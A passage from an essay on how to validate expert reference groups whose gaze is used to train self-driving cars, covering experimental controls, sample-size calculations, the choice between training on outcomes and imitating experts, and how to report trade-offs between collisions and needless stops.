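The fifth step could bring back the circularity. If the developer puts every hidden pedestrian where experts tend to look, the expert version will do better for the same reason that experienced drivers did well on clips chosen to favour them. Drawing the scenarios from crash reports would help, since some crashes happen where nobody thought to look. The developer should also include dangers that experienced drivers tend to miss, such as an approaching motorcycle.

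Some test scenarios should be unlike anything in the training data, such as a street where traffic drives on the other side or a new type of vehicle. A test on familiar streets could miss the main benefit people hope for from process supervision, which is less reliance on misleading clues. It could also miss the main risk, that the experts' habits work only on the roads where they learned them.

Lewis and Fu (2026), in *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation*, show how closely such a comparison can be controlled. They trained small models to predict where a person in a video is looking, using labels from 11 different sources. Every source labelled the same 361,045 training examples, and for each source they used the same training procedure, two model sizes and three random starting points. They decided when to stop training each model by its fit to its own labels,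 so the standard used in the final evaluation did not influence that decision.

The gaze study asked a general vision-language model where person A was looking and included the position of person B's face in the question. The model gave back B's position in 93.4% of cases. As a control, a trivial program always copied B's position, and its labels were about as accurate. Without this control, the model might have seemed to understand gaze, because copying gives the right answer when the two people are looking at each other. A driving experiment could use a similar control, such as a map that always puts attention on the nearest vehicle. If that map did as well as the experts' maps, recording experts would be a waste of money.

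Lewis and Fu also found that training a model on the kind of labels used to judge it did not always give the lowest error. They judged every model against human labels. The larger model's average error, as a fraction of the image, was 0.196 when it was trained on human labels and 0.187 when it was trained on a specialist program's labels, which seem to have been easier to learn. When the researchers also gave the model the position of the person's head, the errors fell to 0.186 and 0.183 respectively, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

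Novice gaze could similarly beat expert gaze just because it is more predictable. Running the five-version experiment with both a small and a large model would help check this. If the novice version led only with the small model, that model probably could not learn what the experts were doing.

The human labels also make Lewis and Fu's experiment a weaker model for driving, because scoring against them measures agreement with people. That may be adequate for a task like reporting where someone is looking, but a self-driving car needs to be tested against a standard that doesn't come from drivers.

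Researchers could also split the experts randomly into two halves and train a version of the system on each. If the two expert versions differed as much as the expert and novice versions, the result would depend more on which individuals took part than on their expertise.

### How many scenarios the test needs

Suppose one version collides in 3 of every 1,000 scenarios and another in 2. If p₁ and p₂ are the two collision rates, the number of scenarios that each version needs is about

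n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. With these rates,

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.002991 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 39,000

Five versions would need about 195,000 scenarios in total, or 39,000 each. With that many, the developer would expect about 117 collisions from the worse version and 78 from the better one. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 3 collisions per 1,000 scenarios versus 2.5, would take about 172,000 scenarios per version.

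Comparing the expert version with each of the other four also makes at least one false result more likely. If the developer corrects for this by dividing the 5% significance level by four, each version needs about 56,000 scenarios instead of 39,000.

The developer can save some effort by running every version through the same scenarios. A scenario helps to tell two versions apart only if exactly one of them collides. Suppose both versions collide in 1.5 of every 1,000 scenarios. That leaves 1.5 in which only the worse version collides and 0.5 in which only the better one does, so about 16,000 shared scenarios would be enough to tell the versions apart.

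These figures assume that the scenarios are independent. A simulator can easily produce 39,000 scenarios by making 100 variants of each of 390 basic situations, with different speeds and colours for the cars. If the results for variants of the same situation have a correlation of 0.05, the developer needs 1 + 99 × 0.05 ≈ 6 times as many scenarios, or about 233,000 per version. Adding new situations would help more than adding more variants.

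More test scenarios also cannot make up for too few training runs. If the developer trains only one expert model and one novice model, a large test will show which of those two models is safer, but the order might reverse if they were retrained.

### If outcomes can choose the people, why not train on outcomes?

Reference groups seem to be either unnecessary or impossible to validate. Suppose the expert version has the fewest collisions. The developer then has a way to score driving that does not depend on experts, and could train the car on that score directly. If no such score exists, the only argument for the experts is that people approve of how they drive, and people who disagree about how cautious a car should be will disagree about the experts too.

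One reply is that outcomes are too rare to train on but common enough to choose a group. Choosing one of five groups takes only about 2.3 bits of information (log₂ 5), while a driving model may have millions of parameters. A hundred or so collisions could be enough to choose the group but too few to train the model much, whereas a gaze map provides a target for every scene. This argument is good when each outcome involves a patient or a real crash, but weaker for a simulator, because a developer who can run 195,000 test scenarios can probably run millions of training scenarios. In the chart-reading experiments, when a checker could score every answer, the advantage of gaze disappeared after reinforcement learning.

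Outcomes can also arrive late. A doctor may not know for months whether a bright spot was a tumour. This delay is a weaker reason to use a reference group when a hospital has enough old scans with known diagnoses, because it can train the system on them as well as use them to compare readers. Delay matters most when conditions change faster than outcomes arrive, such as when a hospital buys a new type of scanner, but then the old comparison of readers may not apply either.

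Another reply is that models learn to exploit outcomes used as a reward. A car penalized for collisions but not for delay could learn to wait at a junction forever. If the developer uses collisions only in a final test, the car has no collision penalty to exploit during training. The developer can still exploit the test by trying many reference groups and keeping the one with the best score. If 20 groups are all exactly as good as a fixed benchmark and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one looks significantly better at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Publishing the plan in advance and confirming the winner on new scenarios would largely prevent this.

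A developer might also validate a group once and then use it for many systems, which could make an expensive test worthwhile, but the group may need retesting when conditions change. In the case of the British hazard perception test, the crash study covered the original filmed clips. Computer-generated clips began to replace them in 2015, but nobody checked the new clips even against driving experience until Helman and colleagues did so ten years later. They call a link with collisions the "gold standard" and recommend testing the new clips for one. Similarly, a reference group validated on one city's streets would need at least a small new test before a developer used it for motorways or another country.

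The last reply is that approval has value apart from results. Suppose a car rarely hits anyone because it drives straight at pedestrians until they jump out of the way. People would still have good reason to object. They may also want a car whose behaviour they can predict, or a medical system whose reasoning a doctor can follow. But if approval matters because the driving affects people, pedestrians have at least as strong a claim to be in the reference group as expert drivers do. Expertise helps much more in judging whether a manoeuvre is safe than in judging whether it is acceptable to frighten someone.

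So the dilemma narrows the case for imitating experts without ruling it out. The case is strongest for tasks with enough outcomes to compare a few groups but too few to train a system. If outcomes are plentiful, a developer should first check whether training on them works just as well. If there are none, the developer should say openly that the system is learning what certain people approve of.

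### What the developer still has to decide

Even a perfect experiment would not choose the standard. Suppose it gives these results for 100,000 scenarios.

| | Expert version | Novice version |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 150 | 120 |
| Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | 50 | 100 |
| Needless stops | 6,000 | 3,000 |

The expert version has fewer collisions overall, 200 compared with 220. But the choice depends on whose safety counts, as it did in the earlier example of hard and gentle braking. Someone who cared only about the people inside the car, and assumed that collisions with vehicles were the main risk to them, would choose the novice version.

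Delay also matters, as it did for the two drivers with different response thresholds. The expert version makes 150 extra stops for each collision it avoids. More data could make that figure more precise, but could not show whether avoiding a collision is worth that many extra stops.

Surveys could show what drivers, passengers and pedestrians think about these trade-offs, but the researchers would have to decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers, which is the same problem as choosing a reference group. Experts are well placed to estimate how many collisions a more cautious car would avoid, but they have no special authority to decide how much delay other people should accept to avoid them, or how to share the remaining risk between people inside and outside the car. A regulator that answers to the public has a better claim to set those limits than a developer whose only customers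 are the people inside the cars.

Developers can make the decision easier to challenge by publishing the raw counts and the results under several standards, as in the example above. Readers could then see whether the expert version wins under every reasonable standard or only under the developer's. Similarly, medical researchers using *GazeXPErT*, whose doctors marked each tumour as certain or uncertain, could report a separate score for each group. A program might do well on the certain tumours and badly on the rest, and a single score would not show this difference.

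Developers should also record who was in the reference group. *GazeXPErT* is again a useful model, because each set of labels includes an anonymous code for the reader and whether the reader was a trainee or experienced. For drivers, the record should include how the developer selected people and whom it excluded, the participants' ages, countries, training and distance driven, and the instructions they received. It should also include whether they were driving or watching, and whether the developer averaged their gaze. If researchers later discover that experienced drivers overlook motorcycles, a developer could use this record to identify which systems had learned from experienced drivers.
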